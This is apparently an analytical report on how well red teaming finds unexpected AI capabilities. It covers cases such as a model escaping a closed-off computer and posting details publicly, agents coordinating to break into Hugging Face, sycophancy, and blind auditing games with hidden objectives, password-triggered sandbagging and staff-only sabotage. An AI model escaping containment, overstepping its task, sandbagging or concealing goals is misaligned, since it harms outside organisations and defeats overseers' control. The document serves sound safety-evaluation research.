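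The organisations also began searching much harder, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI considers the improvement in writing exploits clear but is unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that turned out not to be flaws. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project had used before. If earlier models could have found many of the flaws with the same spending, part of the apparent leap was a capability they already had but nobody had paid to draw out.

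Tools also account for part of it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes trials in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read code and reported possible flaws. The models raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. That changed when Mozilla gave models software to write and run a test for each suspected flaw, which let them discard the ones they couldn't reproduce.

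Anthropic found the model's ability to write exploits before any public release, but it learned late how early versions behaved inside the company. It gave staff the first early version after a 24-hour safety review. In a later test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of what it had done on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. Its automated audits struggled to imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the trouble arose, so this was a failure of elicitation. The audits missed a problem that was mostly a propensity to take reckless shortcuts, though it would have mattered much less in a model that was worse at hacking.

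### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had expected the update to be fairly subtle. The results of its standard behaviour tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. After talking to the model, some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy.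 OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

Elicitation and sampling were probably not the problem, since ordinary conversation brought out the behaviour. The formal tests did not cover sycophancy, and the testers only partly recognised it, but they did raise a concern before the release. The four conditions describe how a team makes a discovery, and this case shows that a company can make much of a discovery and still not act on it.

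The favourable numbers were also not fully independent of the training. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's trials with users rely partly on the same ratings. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable and also raises its score in trials that count those ratings. OpenAI suspects that several changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this.

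*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* argues that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, but also asks what those tests would have shown. A test that looked only for flattery might have passed a model that encouraged people to act on their anger.

The testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was. Perhaps experienced testers feel that many updates are slightly off, and most of those turn out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published how often this happens, so outsiders can't work out the false alarm rate. A vague warning is still a good reason to run more tests, even when it is too weak to justify cancelling a release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases because of such impressions if necessary, even when the numbers look good. It also plans to let interested users try some updates early.

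Sycophancy is a propensity rather than a capability, so the case may understate how hard it is to find a capability. Most people recognise flattery when somebody points it out, but a tester who is not a specialist might not see the significance of an unfamiliar technical skill.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it believed the tests were isolated from the internet. The agents coordinated with one another, reached outside systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI and confirmed the coordination in *Brief independent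 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The first signs had appeared two months before. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

- **8–13 May:** an agent with a task it could not complete tried to get internet access and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving messages for one another.
- **26 May:** by this date some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the unauthorised access.
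- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test and decided that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** after a breakdown, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.
- **8–13 July:** agents reached the internet again and went on to break into Hugging Face.
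- **16–20 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI connected it with its own tests on 20 July, a day after a new alert.

By the end of May, OpenAI had evidence that its agents could communicate and get out of their test environment. The hacking test's scope was too narrow in one respect, because it was designed to measure whether an agent could exploit a flaw, not what else agents did along the way. Elicitation and sampling did not fail, since the agents showed the behaviour repeatedly and both people and monitoring software noticed parts of it.

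OpenAI failed to recognize what was happening, mostly because nobody connected the evidence. One team saw the messages in May and another handled the July breakdown, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted an earlier response. The blocks it put in place on 5 and 6 July addressed particular weaknesses, but the agents found others.

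OpenAI could also have learned from Anthropic's April account of an early version of Mythos Preview, which broke out of a closed-off computer and did more than anyone had asked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes evidence that OpenAI missed in its own training runs. When their tools were missing or broken, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and training sometimes rewarded them for it.

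Still, the attack was not obvious in advance. It surprised one of the three outside investigators, who studies these risks professionally and wrote about it in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. This suggests that the public evidence at the time had not made such an attack look likely. The case also combines a capability with a propensity. OpenAI set out to measure hacking skill and expected to find it, but did not expect agents to pool their efforts and use that skill on another company.

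A similar incident followed at AISI. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), spread across several models, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. At that rate, a team that ran the test ten times would have had a 43% chance of seeing no such action. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but as at OpenAI, staff discovered it through security monitoring rather than the test score.

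### A biology trial with a comparison group

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it proves in use. By 2025, AI models were doing very well on questions about laboratory biology. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

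In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with AI or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

The trial is much too small to show that AI makes no difference. Those percentages are about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. In relative terms, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The models also date from mid-2025. Newer ones may help more, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial of this kind with models from 2026.

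Despite the trial's result, the earlier tests may have been right about what the models knew. Laboratory work takes manual skill, and a novice may not know which question to ask or which answer to trust. The likely mistake was to assume that a model's knowledge would carry over to the person using it. A trial with a comparison group tests that assumption by measuring the model's uplift, which is the difference it makes to people's success.

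A red team that watched only the AI group would have reported that four novices completed the sequence with a model's help. This would sound alarming to anyone who didn't know that five novices had completed it without a model.

A comparison with people working without the model matters less when almost none of them could succeed. Carlini and colleagues mention Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Few of them could have written one alone, so it seems safe to credit the model. Carlini and colleagues do not report how many engineers tried this and got nothing.

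Trials with comparison groups are slow. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a hacking trial, commissioned by AISI, in which 157 people with less than expert skill attempted security challenges. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and ended before Anthropic's staff began using even an early version of Mythos Preview. A developer that waited for such a trial before every release would rarely release on time, but it needs to run some to find out how much its other tests overstate capabilities.

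Informal use can lead people to overestimate a model. In the first weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, several claims circulated inside the company that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. A red team that reports a surprising ability should likewise read the whole exchange to see how much of the idea came from the tester.

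The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, because of the evaluation gap, test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice. It also warns that tests could miss dangerous capabilities because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Tests can also overestimate models. OpenAI's tests made the GPT-4o update look better than it was, and the biology tests probably made the models of 2025 look more useful to novices than they were.

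### Why the cases give no success rate

Cases become public only under certain conditions, and those conditions differ for successes and failures, so we can't conclude from counting these cases that red teaming works a quarter or half of the time.

Let s be the sensitivity of red teaming, r the share of its discoveries that developers publish, and m the share of missed capabilities that later come to light. Among the cases that the public can see, the share of successes is

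apparent success rate = rs / (rs + m(1 − s)).

Suppose red teams find 30% of unexpected capabilities. If developers publish half of these discoveries and a tenth of the missed capabilities come to light, red teams will have found 68% of the publicly known cases. If developers publish a tenth of the discoveries and half of the missed capabilities come to light, that figure will be 8%. Nobody knows what share of discoveries developers actually publish or what share of missed capabilities come to light.

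There are reasons to expect r to be low. A developer that finds a dangerous ability and quietly restricts it may never disclose the finding. Even when it does, no one can observe the harm that would otherwise have followed. For example, nobody knows how many attacks Anthropic prevented by holding back Mythos Preview. A successful precaution can also look unnecessary. Some sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on many benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks too easy to separate the two models.

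The value of m is probably too low as well. A missed capability becomes known only if somebody uses it, someone else notices, and one of them makes it public. People noticed sycophancy because millions were talking to the model. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The count would miss any agents that reached an outside system without leaving a trace, and any skill that no user has yet asked for. Calculator hacking, which did no obvious damage, might have gone unreported if OpenAI's researchers had not been looking for new kinds of misbehaviour.

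False alarms are also poorly recorded, since exposing one can take a randomised trial that few people have the money or time to run. The known cases lean heavily towards hacking, where success is easy to verify and failure can set off a security alarm. An unexpected skill at persuasion, for example, would set off no such alarm, and its effects would be hard to separate from other influences on people's beliefs.

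## What would show that red teaming works on advanced systems

Measuring red teaming's success rate would require an experiment, because a handful of well-documented cases can't establish one. The experiment would need to test a claim precise enough to be proven false. For example, a developer might claim that five testers with 200 hours, permission to fine-tune the model and a fixed computing budget will find at least 90% of the hacking skills that a new model has and its predecessor lacked (the sensitivity). The developer might also claim that the testers will report such a skill in at most 10% of models that have none (the false alarm rate). Both rates could change with the testers' access or budget, the kind of skill, or the model.

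*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI capabilities, similarly argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited the ability. Claims about red teams need the same detail, but at present they rarely include any numbers. CSET concluded that current red teaming can't produce quantifiable results about risk, and wanted a way to show how well one system had been red-teamed compared with another.

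Sensitivity is not enough without the false alarm rate, because a team that reports every possible ability in every model will miss nothing. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming program that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. If q is the share of cases that are real, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, then

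P(real, given an alarm) = qs / (qs + (1 − q)f).

*Agentic Security* puts the detection rate of common scoring programs that match key phrases at about 90% (s = 0.9) and their false alarm rate at about 30% (f = 0.3). If 5% of cases are real, only about 14% of such a program's alarms will be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise that to about 83%.

### Blind trials with planted capabilities

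To measure both rates, someone has to know the right answers. In a blind trial, one group trains hidden abilities or behaviours into some models and not others. A second group examines the models without knowing which are which, and a referee compares its report with the first group's training records. Researchers often call the altered models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

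Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an influential trial of this kind, which they called an auditing game. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even where those ratings were mistaken, and to conceal this objective. (A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training.) According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it queries.

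This was good evidence that people with that much access can find a hidden objective. The game could not be used to estimate sensitivity, because there was only one objective to find. The share of teams that would succeed is also uncertain, since three out of four gives a 95% interval from 19% to 99%. The teams had no unaltered models to examine, so the game could not measure false alarms.

The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game did include such models. Taylor and colleagues gave their testers five models, two that sandbagged and three that were benign. The trainers gave some models odd habits to mislead the testers. A benign model called Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning, and another, Baobab, overused double negatives. One of the sandbaggers, Oak, hid only its hacking ability, and its "password" was an indentation of two spaces instead of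 four in the description of its tools.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes that look for signs of deception inside a model. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three benign models and judged only Cedar, a sandbagger, fit for release. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training Cedar on a single worked example raised its scores so much that they caught it, and they also cleared Maple, but they wrongly cleared Oak.

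In the first phase, the testers caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised false alarms on all three benign models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99% for sensitivity and from about 29% to 100% for the false alarm rate. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate detection rates from a single team of testers and ten models, including those in an easier practice game. Their later analysis suggests that the testers could have caught Oak by training it on one hacking example, which they had no time to do.

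A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answers, but AI agents can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working under realistic conditions solved the game from Marks and colleagues 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 43% of the time, so pooling helped less than one might expect, perhaps because the agents tended to fixate on their early ideas. Another agent, which builds tests for a behaviour that researchers specify, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but testing for a suspected behaviour is probably much easier than working out what to suspect.

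*AuditBench* provides many more models to search. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, self-promotion and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They trained in each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models. An investigating agent talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which gets the model to continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58%.

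A run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right, with no penalty for wrong guesses, so these figures don't show how often the agent raised false alarms. The agent also had trouble recognising what it had found. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

Anthropic has since run a blind game to test its own pre-release audits. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, but only when Anthropic staff were using them. It did not train them to hide what they were doing. Such a game can provide evidence about whether audits catch open sabotage, but testing whether they catch hidden sabotage would require models trained to conceal it.

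### How many capabilities a trial needs

Suppose a red team finds every one of n planted capabilities. If its sensitivity were only s, the chance of this would be sⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is above s, the trial must be large enough that this chance is at most 5%:

sⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log s.

For a sensitivity of 90%, the answer is 29, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. This is the rule of three again, with missed capabilities in place of failures. Allowing the team one miss makes the trial longer:

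| Sensitivity to show | Capabilities needed with no misses | Capabilities needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

A good team can easily fail such a test. If its true sensitivity is 95%, it will find all 29 only about 23% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a developer needs either a team much better than the standard or a longer trial that allows some misses. The developer must also fix the number of capabilities and permitted misses in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding capabilities until the figures look good, and pass by luck.

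By the same calculation, the team must examine 29 models without a planted capability, and raise no alarm on any of them, to show that the false alarm rate is below 10%. Taylor and colleagues allowed 160 person-hours for five models in their first phase, or 32 hours each. At that pace, examining all 58 models, with and without planted capabilities, would take 1,856 hours, or about a year's work for one person. A large developer could do this, but not in the last week before a release.

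The formula treats the planted capabilities as independent, but variants of the same capability are not. A tester who thinks to ask about Russia may find the secret loyalty in all four versions of the model, while one who doesn't may miss it in all four. In *AuditBench*, an agent with ordinary chat found strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs across its four versions, but found undue deference to users in only 17 of 64.

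If an agent found the behaviour in all 56 models, and someone treated these as independent, the result would support a sensitivity above about 95%. But if the four versions of each behaviour stand or fall together, the agent has really passed 14 tests, which support a sensitivity above only about 81%. The truth is probably in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

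where n is the number of models, m the number of versions of each behaviour and ρ the correlation between the results for two versions. With a correlation of 0.5, 56 models are worth about 22 independent ones. Running the agent 16 times on each model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, measures its success on that model more precisely but adds no new behaviours.

Variants are still useful for measuring how much the method of planting affects the result, and the effect is large. Averaged over tools, the agents' success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it. The rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing.

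The 29 capabilities must also be a fair sample of the class of capabilities that the developer's claim covers. Finding 29 planted hacking skills is weak evidence that a team would notice persuasion skills. Nobody can draw a random sample of capabilities that no one has thought of.

### Planted objectives, planted abilities and ordinary training

Marks and colleagues planted an objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues mostly planted tendencies. Finding these is weak evidence that a team could find hidden abilities, which may never appear unless someone sets the right task.

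In Taylor and colleagues' game, the sandbagging models hid abilities, but the testers knew which benchmarks to look at. The game tested whether the testers could draw out an ability and tell sandbagging from real weakness, but not whether they would have thought to look for that ability.

A trial in which a model withholds an ability is also weak evidence about red teaming unless the model meets certain conditions. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) propose three for a model that hides flaws it has found in software. It should be selective, withholding only the flaws that its overseer would also miss. It should be robust, continuing to withhold them when testers try to draw them out. If a few follow-up questions are enough to reveal them, the testers' success is little evidence about harder cases. The model should also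 retain its knowledge of the flaws. If training has destroyed the ability to find them, testers who fail to detect that ability have made no mistake.

None of these trials planted an ability unfamiliar to the testers. To imitate a novel capability more closely, trainers might teach the model an invented cipher or programming language and tell the testers only that the model might be able to do something its predecessor couldn't. This would test whether the testers can choose what to look for and recognize an odd result, as well as whether they can elicit the ability. But trainers can plant only what they can write examples of, so even using an invented cipher is an ability that some person had first.

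It is also doubtful that planted behaviours resemble those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that further training on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a behaviour emerged more diffusely. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much this matters by using seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in conversations about military topics. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Techniques for examining a model's internals still varied widely in how well they revealed the quirk. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers blended it into a model's ordinary post-training data, which is closer to how an unwanted habit would arise.

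Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined one published set of models and found that their conversation quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and that they scored 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. The researchers then retrained the models by another method, and one technique for reading a model's internal activity improved most on the models that had recovered most of their general ability. Planting can therefore make a behaviour harder to find as well as easier, so a developer can't assume that a trial overstates its red team's ability.

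In a 2026 review of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic states that its pre-release audits did not warn it of misalignment as severe as what it later found. Nobody had planted that misalignment as a test. One miss is not enough to estimate the audits' sensitivity, and it concerns a propensity rather than a capability, but it gives some reason for caution about relying on high scores on planted cases.

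### Trials on an older model

Instead of planting abilities in a model, a test could use abilities that people overlooked in a real model and discovered later. There should be plenty of these, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after a system is in use. Two good candidates would be the arithmetic that text-davinci-002 could do when asked to think step by step, and GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit most of a set of software flaws when it had better tools.

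One test would be to give testers an old model, along with the tools and publications available when it was released, and compare their findings with a list of capabilities discovered later. If the testers found most of the capabilities on the list, this would show that their methods can uncover abilities that arose in ordinary training and that the original testers missed, which a test using planted capabilities cannot show.

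Hindsight is a problem for a test based on step-by-step prompting, because every specialist now knows about it and an AI red teamer has probably read about it in training. Organisers could instead use discoveries that are not yet public. When a developer finds a new ability in a model already in use, it could keep the finding private for a few weeks and have a separate team examine the same model. If the ability is dangerous, the developer can put safeguards in place during the trial without telling the testers why. For discoveries that are already public, organisers could use an automated red teamer whose training data ended before the discovery, although it might be weaker than current ones.

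Even with perfect secrecy, the list would contain only abilities that somebody had already found. Those are probably easier to find than the ones still hidden, so the trial would overstate red teaming's sensitivity. False alarms would also be harder to count, because a reported ability that is missing from the list might be real. The organisers would have to check each extra report, and some of those checks might be the trial's most valuable result.

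### Independent teams

Several teams could also test the same current model without talking to one another. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Those tests concerned propensities, but companies could test capabilities the same way.

Replication is most useful for catching false alarms. If a second team can reproduce an ability using the first team's report, the finding probably doesn't depend on a scoring error or on a tester who supplied part of the answer. Replication also shows how much the results depend on who does the testing. If one team finds eight abilities in a model and an equally well-funded team finds two, neither team's report alone deserves much trust.

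Agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing remains because, as with overlap estimates, the teams may share blind spots. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing teams that differ in expertise and methods, and can check for shared blind spots by planting several abilities of varying difficulty in the model they all test. If every team finds the same easy abilities and misses the same hard ones, their agreement does not show that the search was complete. Planting abilities would change the model, so the teams would also need time with an unaltered copy.

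### Forecasts that someone scores later

Red teams could also record their expectations before a release, as OpenAI did with its simulated forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. A team might give a 30% chance that somebody will get the model to complete a certain kind of attack within six months for less than $1,000. It could also forecast how many abilities missing from its report people will discover. An outside body would hold the forecasts and score them when the forecast period ended.

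If about three in ten of the team's 30% forecasts came true, and about nine in ten of its 90% forecasts, this would show that its probabilities are reliable. A developer deciding on a release needs to know whether they are at least as much as it needs to know how many abilities the team found. Showing this would take many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated team that made ten forecasts of 30% would see one or none come true about 15% of the time.

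Whether a forecast attack happens in real use depends on more than the model, since the developer may block it or nobody may try it. Forecasts about later tests largely avoid both problems. The team could predict what a different team, with ten times the budget and permission to fine-tune, will find in a version of the model without safeguards. The results would arrive in weeks rather than months, and the developer's safeguards could not affect them. The test would still leave out attacks that millions of users might think of, so a few forecasts about real use would be worth keeping.

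### How the evidence would enter a safety case

A regulator or a company's board would need these results as part of an argument about a particular release. In other industries, that argument is often a safety case, a practice the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

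The simplest kind of safety case for AI is an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as the developer arguing that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for hacking. It begins with the procedure Barnett and Thiergart describe, in which the developer lists possible harms, such as helping a person without technical skills to exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, and tests the model on proxy tasks. The template then adds a score the model must not reach on each task, and an argument that the testers drew out the model's full ability, so that neither weak testing methods nor sandbagging explains a low score.

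The template also has a place for "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. One is that a company eager to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly.

Results from blind trials would be most useful for the argument that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting that argument with records of the testers' work, independent reviews, compliance with published guidelines, and fine-tuning. Apart from fine-tuning, these mainly show that the testers were careful. A trial with planted abilities would measure how often such careful testing finds them, and a developer could use that rate as the sensitivity in the formula for what a clean result is worth.

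Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the template as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. For example, if the argument depends on five independent claims, a developer that is 95% sure of each should be only about 77% sure that all five hold.

The template helps much less with unexpected abilities. It separates conventional cyberattacks, which a developer can list, from novel ones, which the developer may not be able to foresee. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release, a promise to revise the safety case and a plan for taking the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm might come faster than the developer can respond, and that companies have strong reasons not to shut down a product. A red team that had found 29 of 29 unfamiliar planted abilities would give the developer evidence to add to the safety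 case before release. That evidence would support the claim about novel attacks only to the extent that planted abilities resemble real ones, so the developer would still need the monitoring.

Such trials could address weaknesses that reviewers have already found in published arguments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers. The review concludes that only two of the five stealth tests gave the argument meaningful support. Several tests measured overlapping abilities, so, like variants of one planted behaviour, they provided less evidence together than separate tests would. The argument was also partly circular because it relied on the test results being accurate, although a model with even modest strategic awareness would have a reason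 to do badly. Running the same tests on a model trained to underperform would show whether they can detect deliberate underperformance.

When a safety argument relies on a clean result, how reassuring that result is depends on how often the assessment detects problems that exist. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One of the report's four general claims is that an alignment assessment found no evidence of a problem.

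### Whether the results carry over to stronger models

All these trials use current models, but the worry is about more capable ones. A stronger model may be better at recognising a test or concealing what it can do, and its work may be too advanced for the testers to judge. A red team that finds all 29 planted abilities in a current model might therefore miss some in a later one. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their ways of planting a behaviour comes closest to the difficulty of auditing future models, so they recommend testing any auditing method on models with behaviours planted in many different ways.

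Developers can repeat the trial with every new generation of systems, much as other industries keep safety cases up to date from the start of a system's development until its retirement. They can also leave a margin for error. Stelling and colleagues want the thresholds in safety frameworks to include one, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds so that a small improvement in how people use a model doesn't immediately make it dangerous.

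A developer could use past trials to set a margin for sensitivity. Suppose a team's sensitivity was 92% on one generation of models and 85% on the next, before it updated its methods. Until it has results for a third generation, the developer might assume another seven-point drop, to 78%. If it thought there was a 20% chance that the new model had a dangerous ability, a clean report would lower that to about 5%, compared with about 2% at 92% sensitivity. The developer could then decide if 5% was low enough or if it should add safeguards.

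This answers much of the objection, since a developer can run the trial on the new model itself before releasing it. Repeating the trial protects against both gradual and sudden declines, as long as they show up on planted abilities. It protects less well against a model that learns to behave differently when it has a planted ability. It does not protect at all against a model with skills that no person has, since nobody could plant such a skill or check whether the testers had found it.

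Researchers can approximate that situation by giving the testing to people or models who know less than the model under test. In Finke and colleagues' experiments, a weaker model plays the part of the human overseer. Trials with progressively wider gaps between tester and model would show how fast sensitivity falls, and a developer could extrapolate the curve to gaps not yet tested. Like forecasts of the abilities themselves, this forecast could fail if sensitivity drops sharply beyond the widest gap tested.
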